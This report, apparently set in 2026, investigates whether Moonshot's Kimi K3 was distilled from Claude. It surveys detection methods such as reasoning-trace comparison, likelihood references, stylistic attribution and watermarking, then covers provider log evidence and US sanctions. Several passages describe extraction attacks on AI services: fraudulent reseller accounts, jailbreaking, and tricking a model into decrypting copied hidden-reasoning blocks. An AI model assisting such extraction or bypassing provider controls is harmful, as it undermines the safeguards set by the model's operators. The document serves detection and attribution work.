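Kimi K3 is an open-weight language model with 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI presented on 16 July 2026. Within days, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling it from Claude, Anthropic's family of closed models. This reverses the Composer 2 case, where the source model was open and the suspect was closed. Anyone can download K3, but only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so outsiders can't use HuRef, AWM or REEF to compare the two. Even Anthropic might find nothing with these methods, because distillation doesn't require copying weights. Investigators have to look for traces of Claude's text in what K3 writes and in the probabilities it assigns to words.

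According to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had used Anthropic's model Fable to develop K3. He cited information held by the American authorities. A screenshot of K3 calling itself Claude was already circulating, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 did so in a significant share of its answers.

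Moonshot denied the accusations, according to Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian summary of a CNN report. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that several researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence of distillation.

### Four borrowed words

Anthropic and OpenAI hide most of their models' written reasoning from users. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) compared open-weight models with approximate transcripts of this hidden reasoning. The team came from Tübingen, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the research programme MATS and the security company Snyk. They had one transcript from Claude Opus 4.8 and one from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for each of 90 problems, 78 from programming contests and 12 from a mathematics competition. None of the transcripts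 came from Fable, the model that Kratsios had named.

Six open-weight models solved the same problems: K3, its predecessors Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Inkling from the American company Thinking Machines. In one condition, each model reasoned as usual. In others, the researchers started the model's reasoning with four words from Opus, Sol, Kimi K2.5 or its own earlier reasoning and let it continue. They removed these words before the analysis.

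The next step measured how well a simple classifier could distinguish each model's reasoning from the Opus or Sol transcripts by the frequency of short character strings. A lower AUC means the texts are more alike.

| Model | Opening words from | Compared with | AUC without the opening | AUC with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
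| Kimi K3 | Kimi K2.5 | Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 and Inkling stayed at 0.98 or above against both closed models, even when the researchers supplied up to 16 words. None of the six models moved towards Opus or Sol when the earlier words were its own.

These shifts are small. The classifier could still distinguish K3's reasoning from that of either closed model nearly every time, although The Indian Express wrote that K3 produced "strikingly similar outputs" for certain prompts.

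The third row of the table also weakens the case against Moonshot. An opening from Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, brought K3 at least as close to Opus as an opening from Opus itself did. K3 may simply write differently when its reasoning begins with another model's words. Its usual reasoning is clipped and ungrammatical, while the borrowed openings often read like ordinary sentences. K2.5 might also have learned some of its style from Claude, which would make it a poor control. A measure based on characteristic phrases supports the accusation a little more. On a scale from 0 to 1, K3's overlap with Opus was 0 without an opening, 0.13 with K2.5's and 0.18 with Opus's.

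For Opus, the first word or first few words produced most of the effect, and more words added little. Panfilov and colleagues compare the words to a cue that seems to bring out a style K3 already has, since a model learning the style from the fragment should keep changing as the fragment gets longer.

K3 resembles Sol even without borrowed words. When the researchers listed the 40 most characteristic words and phrases of each model, 12 appeared on both lists, including hedges such as "perhaps" and "likely". No other model came close to this overlap without help. K3's own reasoning also begins with the mistake "We need need" in at least three of the examples printed in the paper, as does a transcript from GPT-5, an older OpenAI model. A shared mistake can be good evidence, as in the Llama3-V dispute, but a few examples don't show how common this one is in other models.

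### From the reasoning to the answer

The researchers found a clearer effect in the answers that users see. They took 30 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, and started K3's reasoning with the first 1 per cent of Opus's, often only about five tokens. K3 then wrote the rest of the reasoning and the whole answer. The researchers sampled many answers, found the one that best matched the beginning of Opus's answer, and measured how many words and short phrases the two shared. The table shows the average overlap.

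| Model answering | Opening and reference answer from | Science questions, without and with the opening | Other questions, without and with the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Opus 4.8 | 0.160, 0.305 | 0.203, 0.289 |
| Inkling | Opus 4.8 | 0.205, 0.217 | 0.239, 0.241 |
| Kimi K3 | Inkling | 0.337, 0.359 | 0.263, 0.272 |

The opening increased K3's overlap with Opus on 29 of the 30 questions. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the two increases in K3's overlap with Opus were statistically significant.

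The experiment lacks a control to show whether an opening from Inkling would also make K3 answer more like Opus. The researchers compared K3's answer after that opening only with Inkling's answer. If it would, the effect would be weak evidence about Opus. The result with K2.5's opening in the reasoning test makes this a serious possibility.

Panfilov and colleagues also checked whether K3 had memorised the hidden reasoning. An investigator with access to a model's log-probabilities can calculate the chance that it will produce an exact passage by multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens, without sampling any text. For example, a passage of 16 tokens with a probability of 0.24 each would appear about once in 8 billion attempts. K3 would need roughly 10 billion attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's reasoning, so the test found no evidence of memorisation.

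After the short opening, K3 would need about 400,000 attempts to reproduce 16 tokens of Opus's visible answer, which corresponds to an average probability of about 0.45 per token. Inkling and DeepSeek-V4-Flash would need more than 100 trillion. On ten mathematics problems, K3 could reproduce part of Sol's visible answer within about 100 attempts after its own reasoning. No other model in the test could do this within 100 million. If these figures reflect distillation, they suggest training on visible answers, which any customer can collect, more than on hidden reasoning.

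The researchers write that their analysis "cannot causally establish distillation". The transcripts may contain errors, most of the problems come from two narrow fields, and different hosting companies ran the models with settings the researchers didn't control. The Indian Express's report on the study includes a comment from Anthropic about the security of its service but no reply from Moonshot.

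### Measuring the change since an earlier model

A more direct test would measure whether K3 assigns unusually high probability to Claude's text. Probability alone is a poor guide, because some text is easy for every model to predict. In the K3 study, most of the models even assigned lower probability, on average, to their own reasoning than to reasoning from other models.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get around this by comparing the suspect with an earlier model from the same line of development. Most of the team is at the University of California, Berkeley, and one member works at OpenAI, which has an interest in detecting distillation. The investigator collects answers from several possible teachers and calculates

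f = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

for each answer. Here ℓ_S is the average negative log-probability per token under the suspect and ℓ_R is the same figure under the earlier model, which they call the reference. The score is high if the text has become much easier to predict since the earlier model.

Suppose the suspect's figures are 0.9 for teacher A's text and 0.6 for teacher B's, where a lower figure means the model finds the text more probable. The reference model's figures are 1.4 and 0.7, so it also finds B's text easier to predict. The suspect improves on the reference by 0.5 for A and only 0.1 for B, which makes A the more likely teacher.

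To test the method, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on the outputs of Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They kept the 19 students that had improved and added a fourth candidate teacher, Google's Gemma-3-27B, which had taught none of them. The method identified the correct teacher for all 19. Using plain likelihood instead identified the correct teacher for 29 per cent of Llama's students and none of the other teachers' students.

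The reported p-values are as low as 4 in 10¹²¹, which is the chance of the same teacher winning 200 prompts in a row if each of four candidates were equally likely to win. This rules out luck in the choice of prompts, but the suspect may have moved closer to one candidate's style for a reason other than distillation, which would also show up on prompt after prompt. Rawat and colleagues therefore conclude that distillation happened only if the best candidate's lead over the runner-up significantly exceeds a threshold set on other models and two separate sets of prompts point to the same teacher.

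The method needs the suspect's log-probabilities for supplied text, so it is a grey-box test, although the paper calls it black-box. An investigator with K3's weights can compute them without Moonshot's help, and visible answers from Claude and GPT would be enough to test it on. A good reference model is harder to find. Kimi K2.6 is an obvious choice, but if Moonshot had already trained it on Claude's outputs, K3 might show little further change. Rawat and colleagues also tested only students whose last training stage used one teacher's answers, while a model of K3's size may have had several teachers at different stages.

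### Students that have been trained again

Developers often train a distilled model further before release, and they may never publish the earlier version. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents SCOUT, a test for this situation that needs only text from the suspect model and the candidate teachers.

Software replaces each word with its part of speech, so that "the simple answer" becomes determiner, adjective, noun. The investigator counts sequences of three to five of these labels in each candidate's answers and averages the counts into a profile. The investigator then removes the 15 per cent of sequences that distinguish the candidates least and measures how far the suspect's answers are from each profile.

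Some profiles are close to everybody's writing, so SCOUT adjusts for how far the other candidates are from each one:

Z(S, T) = (1/N) Σ_i [δ_i(S, T) − μ_i(T)] / σ(T)

Here δ_i(S, T) is the distance between the suspect S's answer to prompt i and candidate T's profile, μ_i(T) is the average distance of the other candidates' answers to that prompt, σ(T) is the standard deviation of their distances, and N is the number of prompts. The candidate with the lowest Z is the likely teacher. Suppose a suspect's average distance is 0.30 from candidate A's profile and 0.25 from candidate B's. The other candidates average 0.40 from A and 0.24 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both. The suspect scores −2 for A and 0.2 for B, so A is the likely teacher even though B's profile is closer. If the lowest score is not clearly below the next lowest, SCOUT gives no verdict.

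Jang and colleagues tested this on 12 public models descended from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had made the 12 by training the students further, mostly with reinforcement learning and without more of R1's answers. The table shows how many of the 12 each method traced to R1 on two sets of mathematics prompts (OpenMathInstruct and s1) and two sets of conversation prompts (OASST1 and Dolly).

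| Method | OpenMathInstruct | s1 | OASST1 | Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reference-based, with the model before distillation | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Reference-based, with the distilled parent | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Language model as judge (Solar Pro 4) | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |

The reference-based method failed almost completely on conversation. It also failed when the reference model had itself learned from R1, because the comparison then measured only the later training.

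SCOUT's perfect score is limited evidence of its accuracy, because all 12 suspects had the same teacher, R1, and came from only two parents. A method biased towards R1 could do equally well. The main check against such a bias in this test was that SCOUT didn't attribute the two original models, from before distillation, to R1. Jang and colleagues also warn that exact attribution may be impossible when the candidates are successive releases or have learned from one another, which would make Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable difficult candidates.

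### The same students with and without probabilities

Chen and Du's experiment, presented as a poster for a November 2026 conference, compared grey-box and black-box evidence on the same students. Besides the log-probability score described earlier, they used a black-box measure of how often the suspect's most likely next token was the one the teacher wrote. On single questions, this measure had an AUC of 0.635, slightly lower than the log-probability score's, but over all 500 questions both measures separated distilled from independent students perfectly.

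Weak evidence can add up this quickly. For log-probabilities, the single-question AUC of 0.672 corresponds to a gap of about 0.63 standard deviations between the two groups, if their scores are normally distributed. Adding up the scores from 500 independent questions would multiply the gap by √500, or about 22, to roughly 14 standard deviations. Real questions aren't fully independent, so the gap is probably smaller, but it could shrink a lot before the groups overlapped.

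For the black-box measure, the investigator has to give the suspect model the beginning of the teacher's text, record the next token it produces, and repeat this at every position. An ordinary chat service may not let a user continue a half-written answer this way, so the measure can be hard to use even though it needs only the model's outputs. With an open-weight model such as K3, one pass through the text gives the next token at every position.

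A larger problem is that the independent students used as controls had learned only reference answers. The test may therefore detect that a model has learned to write out reasoning without showing whose reasoning it learned. Students trained on a different teacher's reasoning would have been a better control.

Chen and Du also tried to hide the distillation by training students on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. These students scored lower, especially when another model, Mistral, wrote the paraphrases, but the test still flagged all of them at a false positive rate of about 5 per cent.

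An open-weight release lets testers use the student's weights as well as its probabilities. Qin Shi and colleagues presented a method for doing this at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It uses the student's weights to construct artificial inputs, sends these to the teacher's API and compares the two models' responses statistically. They tested it on image classifiers and models that generate images from text. Constructing inputs for a language model is harder because text consists of separate tokens, while an image can change by tiny amounts, so the results don't show how well the method would work on K3.

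### Planting a bias in the teacher's text

A company that expects others to copy its outputs can watermark them. A common method uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list at each step, then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Marked text therefore contains more green tokens than ordinary text, which should have about as many as chance predicts. A student model trained on enough marked text can learn part of this bias toward green tokens.

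The usual version raises every green token's logit by the same amount, including those of tokens that the student would hardly ever choose. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, put most of the bias where a student is likely to learn it. They use a smaller proxy model to stand in for the unknown student. If q_t is the proxy's probability for token t and L is its total probability for all green tokens, the change to the teacher's logit is proportional to

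Δ_t = q_t · (1 − L) for a green token

Δ_t = −q_t · L for a red token

Suppose the proxy gives two green tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, and a red token 0.3. L is then 0.7, and the changes are 0.18, 0.03 and −0.21. The likely green token gets six times the boost of the unlikely one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this weighting lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same level of teacher accuracy. Stronger evidence requires either more test text or a stronger bias, which makes the teacher's answers worse.

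To test a student, the investigator gives it many pieces of text and measures how much it favours green tokens as the next token. If the student is open-weight, the investigator can read the total probability it assigns to green tokens after each text. If the student is closed, the investigator sees only one sampled token after each text, which is either green or red.

The difference can be large. Suppose half the tokens should be green by chance and distillation has raised the share to 0.52. A sampled token counts as 1 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. For the shift of 0.02 to equal three standard errors, the investigator needs

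3 · 0.5 / √n = 0.02, so n = 5,625

sampled tokens. If the exact probabilities vary from text to text with a standard deviation of only 0.1, the calculation becomes

3 · 0.1 / √n = 0.02, so n = 225

and the investigator needs 225 texts. The advantage depends on that spread. A model that is almost certain of its next token gives the green list a probability near 0 or 1, which increases the spread, and at 0.3 the investigator would need 2,025 texts.

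Xu and colleagues' formula doesn't show this benefit, because it ignores the spread and is the same for open and closed students. It gives a cautious p-value, exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where n is the number of observations, g is the measured share and γ is the share expected by chance. In the example, the p-value is 0.011 for 5,625 observations and 0.84 for 225. To benefit from the exact probabilities, an investigator would have to use a test that takes the spread into account.

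### A watermark detected from text alone

Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) have since narrowed the gap between open and closed students in *Watermark Basins*. They used watermarks that, averaged over possible keys, leave the teacher's probabilities unchanged. They trained one student on marked text and another on unmarked text from the same teacher, then compared how the students' weights had changed. Both students' weights moved in a direction associated with the task, but marked text added a small movement in another direction, which depended on the secret key. For example, if learning the task changed two weights by (3, 0) and training on marked text changed them by (3, 0.2), the difference of (0, 0.2) would come from the watermark.

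An outsider can't see this movement in a closed student, so the method estimates it from text. The investigator feeds the suspect's answers to a small probe model and computes the gradient, the change in the probe's weights that would make those answers more probable. The investigator repeats this for teacher text marked with the real key and for text marked with each of many decoy keys that the teacher never used. After removing the directions that ordinary models share, the investigator ranks the keys by how closely their gradients align with the suspect's.

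If M is the number of decoys and r is the number that score at least as high as the real key, the p-value is

p = (1 + r) / (M + 1)

If 999 decoy keys all score lower than the real key, the p-value is 0.001. This holds however the scores are distributed, because if the suspect model never learned from marked text, the real key is just another random key and is as likely as any decoy to score highest.

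Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 students of a DeepSeek model on mathematics, using watermarks that depended on windows of preceding text of different lengths. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the method detected 79 per cent of students with the shortest window and 45 per cent with a three-token window. The best earlier text-only detector found 29 and 1.3 per cent, respectively. That earlier detector counted favoured tokens directly, but only where particular sequences recurred, and lost most of its power when the teacher had written at a low temperature.

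Text alone can therefore provide strong evidence if the teacher's owner has planned ahead. Students with open weights are still easier to test. Chang and colleagues report that further training on unmarked text can weaken the signal in a student's answers, but that an investigator with the weights can still identify it easily. Quantisation, pruning and reinforcement learning did not weaken the text-only test. A negative result applies only to the subject tested, so an audit of a student's mathematics might miss that it learned programming from the teacher.

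These methods came too late for K3. Chang and colleagues say that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, and Moonshot had already presented K3 in July. Anthropic could test a later Kimi model this way.

### Other reasons for a resemblance

Even if K3 learned from Claude's text, Moonshot needn't have collected it from Anthropic's service. People publish chatbot answers on websites and in public datasets, and a company that gathers text from the web will pick some of them up. A model can learn Claude's name, headings and common phrases this way. K3's tendency to call itself Claude is therefore weak evidence that Moonshot collected text from Anthropic's service, although a high rate of such answers would suggest that K3's training data contained many answers in which Claude names itself.

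Shared web data doesn't easily explain why K3 and GLM-5.2 moved towards Opus while Inkling and DeepSeek-V3.1 did not, though the models' developers may have collected text at different times or filtered it differently. DeepSeek-V3.1 dates from August 2025, so its training data would contain fewer answers from recent Claude models than K3's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is newer and also showed no unusual resemblance in the test of exact passages, but that was a different experiment.

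K3 and Claude could also have learned from a common third teacher, or K3 could have learned Claude's style through another model. If one developer trains an open-weight model on Claude's answers and another trains on that model's outputs, the second developer's model may resemble Claude even though that developer never used Claude's text. A reference-based test or SCOUT could then identify Claude as the source if the intermediate model wasn't among the candidates. Such links are plausible because GLM-5.2's reasoning was already somewhat close to Kimi K2.5's in the August study, without any borrowed words. The classifier's AUC for that pair was 0.95, lower than the 0.97 for K3 and Sol, but the K2.5 texts were cut short, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

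A developer might also buy conversation logs from a data vendor or from another company that uses Claude, with or without knowing where the logs came from. The model would then have learned directly from Claude's answers, and a distillation test should detect it. A watermark can't distinguish these purchases from deliberate collection, because the training data contains the same marked text either way. It can rule out a chance similarity in style, but a student that learned through an intermediate model might also pick up a weakened signal.

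Investigators would need the developer's data records or evidence from the services that supplied the text to find out how Claude's text reached a student model.

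## Account logs: attribution without examining the suspect model

A company that sells access to a closed model can look for distillation without testing anyone else's model, because it logs the requests it answers. These logs typically contain the prompt, the answer, the time, the account, the payment details and the IP address, which identifies the connection the request came from. A distiller has to collect many answers, which tends to leave a pattern in the logs.

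Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Chinese developers who want Claude's answers often go through resellers, which open accounts under false identities and forward their customers' requests. Anthropic's investigators therefore have to work out which accounts belong together and who is behind them.

### From repeated prompts to a company's name

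Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any customer might send this once, but if hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, somebody is probably collecting training data.

Investigators need further evidence to link the accounts to a company. Suppose 300 accounts send variations of one prompt through a reseller in Singapore, and 40 of them share a payment card. The card links those 40 to one another but not to any company. If one of the 40 once connected from a company's office network, investigators have a lead to that company. They can attribute more of the other 299 accounts to it if the links between the accounts are strong.

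In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude in this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and said it had attributed each campaign "with high confidence".

| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and metadata that led to specific researchers |
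| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

Metadata here means information that accompanies a request, such as details of the sender's software. Matching it to named employees is strong evidence if the match is correct, but Anthropic did not publish the metadata. Researchers can measure how often a fingerprint test wrongly matches unrelated models, but "high confidence" comes with no comparable figure for how often a provider's investigators name the wrong company.

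### The case against Alibaba and others

In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of having 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The company described this as "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" in the letter, which is quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

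The numbers were much higher by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns to seven Chinese companies, again with high confidence. The table shows the five for which it gives totals. The daily averages assume each campaign ran for the whole period.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
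| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign involved nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is up to about 860 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, a rate few human customers would reach.

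The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in time. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the letter fell in May or later, more than 120 million others must have followed in the eight weeks after 5 June, unless Anthropic later linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba. Outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from new requests.

A large number of exchanges doesn't show why the customer wanted them. Piyush Sharma, who runs the security company Tuskira, told CyberScoop in July that with so many exchanges "the goal was clearly replication". But Anthropic reported in September that Alibaba also used Claude to build its research infrastructure and work on model architecture. A company can break Anthropic's rules by using Claude for programming, even if it never trains a model on the answers.

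The content of the requests is better evidence of their purpose. Anthropic says Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request, making Claude write out its reasoning between special tags before answering. According to the same report, Zhipu sent captured reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned up for training, and SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If these claims are accurate, the logs record part of the student's training process as well as the teacher's answers.

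### OpenAI's account of July's requests

OpenAI made a narrower claim on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which concerns attempts to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. The service sends this reasoning to the customer's software as an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. The campaign's operators copied blocks from one conversation into another and asked the model there to decrypt and transcribe them.

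OpenAI first saw such activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, an average of at most about four each. A limit on each account's volume would have missed these users, but their prompts followed a common pattern. OpenAI found related patterns among more than 15,000 users and says it had stopped the campaign by 28 July.

OpenAI was unsure whether all the operators belonged to one group, but it attributed a "core cluster" to individuals associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company cited no technical evidence for this attribution and withheld further information "for security reasons". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot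 AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that OpenAI didn't say how many requests succeeded or how many of the users it had linked to Moonshot.

Requests of this kind can come from researchers as well as distillers. The researchers who compared Kimi K3 with hidden reasoning obtained their transcripts through a related attack, also in early July. OpenAI would need evidence about who was behind an account to distinguish such research from commercial copying.

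Anthropic says that Moonshot used almost the same technique on Claude. The charge is more credible because two providers with separate logs accuse Moonshot of similar conduct. However, Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation, so the two attributions may not be independent.

In July, Moonshot denied an accusation about Kimi K3, but the denial does not settle whether Moonshot's employees sent the requests. DeepSeek and MiniMax do not appear to have replied publicly to Anthropic's accusations.

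### Requests, answers and models

Logs record requests, but an investigator has to infer who ultimately received the answers. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that Alibaba had used, the traffic moved to a second group that also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so it would have been wrong to attribute every request from those accounts to Alibaba. Anthropic doesn't explain how it determined which requests came from which company.

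A company can also obtain Claude's answers without appearing in Anthropic's logs. Some resellers save their customers' conversations and sell them, and Anthropic says that SenseTime trained on transcripts bought from data vendors. In that case the logs would point to the customers who asked the questions, or to the reseller. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up a shell company to resell American models and appears to have collected customers' exchanges through it.

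Investigators who rely on account logs may identify the wrong model. A laboratory that collects Claude's answers in May might have several models in training, abandon one of them, or discard the data as too poor to use. A test that finds Claude's influence in a suspect model's probabilities or text is evidence that the answers affected that particular model, though it can't show how the developer obtained them.

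Account logs can show that an output-only test may have examined the wrong model. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. An investigator who tested Moonshot's service during that time might have received Claude's text and mistaken it for evidence that Kimi was distilled from Claude. Running Kimi's downloaded weights on another machine avoids this problem.

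Outsiders can also repeat such a test, as they did in the Upstage dispute, but they can't check Anthropic's logs. Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only a description of the evidence. It has good reasons not to release the records, which contain customers' prompts and would help distillers avoid detection. An independent auditor could examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

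Such a check matters because the accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic also used the campaigns in its February post to argue for restricting chip exports to China, and in its June letter it asked Congress to penalise the laboratories responsible.

### What the US government has said

On 23 April 2026 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued NSTM-4, a memorandum signed by Kratsios that accuses foreign entities, principally in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The methods it describes concern access to the models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes a passage about tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking, which means using prompts to get around a model's restrictions.

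PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026) reports that the memorandum relies on information the government holds and that the administration promised to work with American companies to identify such activity. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that the government should add specific ways to hold distillers accountable and deal with their access to advanced chips.

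In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI were more specific in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of extracting billions of tokens, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. It also makes claims about particular models, for example that Moonshot used "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

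Anthropic's report from the same month doesn't clearly support that claim. It says the campaigns targeted Opus-class models and that one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. However, the only attempt on Fable it describes was Zhipu's. The agencies may have other information.

Some of the advisory's details can't be right as written. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek had published the first version of R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the stated period. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that Moonshot could have downloaded.

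The advisory recommends three immediate actions: monitoring accounts and prompts, subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. None involves testing the accused companies' models, even though anyone can download K3. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs providers should look for, such as round-the-clock use without normal human variation and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits.

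The agencies suggest varying the reasoning, introducing stylistic inconsistencies and sending suspected distillers to a weaker model, but these changes could make it harder to test the student model later. A test such as SCOUT looks for the teacher's consistent habits of style, which a student would be less likely to learn from deliberately inconsistent answers. A provider could instead watermark the answers with a different secret key for each suspected group of accounts. If one group's watermark were later detected in a published model, it would link the model to that group's requests.

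The agencies call distillation legitimate in itself but object to coordinated extraction, misuse of accounts and attempts to get around providers' controls, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. An analysis from China's Fudan University instead calls the response to distillation a new round of technology controls and attributes it to American unease about Chinese open-source models.

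### Reasonable cause to believe

One available sanction is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods, software and technology. A committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation by majority vote. Under the regulations, there must be "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the organisation has been involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

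This is a low standard of proof. American courts use the phrase "specific and articulable facts" for a police officer's decision to stop someone briefly, which requires less evidence than an arrest. The regulation also concerns what an organisation does or might do, not what its models contain. Logs that connect a company's employees with thousands of fraudulent accounts could therefore be enough for a listing if the committee decides that distillation harms American interests. The Commerce Department listed SenseTime in 2019 over surveillance in Xinjiang and Zhipu in January 2025 over support for China's military modernisation, so neither listing depended on distillation.

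How much a fingerprint would add depends on the strength of the logs. The table shows how the result of a watermark test would change the probability that a company's model learned from the marked answers, if the test detects 79 per cent of students and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other models. Those are the best figures that Meta's researchers reported for text alone.

| Probability from the logs | After a positive test | After a negative test |
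|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.5% | 5% |
| 95% | over 99.9% | 80% |

Testing the suspect model for marked text can make a large difference when the account logs are weak, perhaps because the company bought its transcripts from a reseller. If the logs are already convincing, a positive result adds little, and a negative result doesn't clear the company. But a model can also pick up marked text from public datasets, so even a certain match wouldn't by itself show that the company did anything the regulation covers.

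A fingerprint would be most useful for checking the accusation. The committee can act on classified or confidential evidence that the accused company never sees, so a listed company can ask for removal but would struggle to rebut the logs. If the case includes a test on published weights, the company and independent researchers can rerun it with unrelated models as controls. For a watermark test, the provider would also have to share the secret key or let a trusted third party run the test.

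Other sanctions could make evidence from the model more important. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, in force since January 2023, covers foreign persons who knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft also poses a significant threat to the United States. A distilled model would be evidence of a benefit, but whether answers sold to customers can be trade secrets is unsettled. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced another measure, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, in April 2026. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, it would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

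## Open-weight releases in 2026: what investigators gain and lose

In July 2026, American officials accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude. Moonshot continued to publish its models, posting the weights of K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on Hugging Face on 4 November. Alibaba, which Anthropic had accused in June, launched a new flagship model on 16 November but kept its weights private.

### Who still publishes leading models

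TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as Moonshot's flagship. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, Moonshot justifies open-weight models by saying they let more organisations inspect and secure their own software. But it removed hacking-related material from the training data because it doesn't want to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

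Enforcing the licence again depends on knowing where a model came from. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that very large products must display the model's name, as with K2.5. A company that sells access to the model and takes in more than $20 million a year must also sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model at about the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was among the open-weight models in the August study of K3. OpenAI sells access to its GPT-6 models without publishing their weights, but its gpt-oss models from 2025 are open-weight.

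Alibaba has alternated between releasing model weights and withholding them. It published so many Qwen models that the family became the most downloaded on Hugging Face, but it has often kept the best ones private.

| Date | Alibaba model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Max | Private |
| September 2025 | Qwen3-Max | Private |
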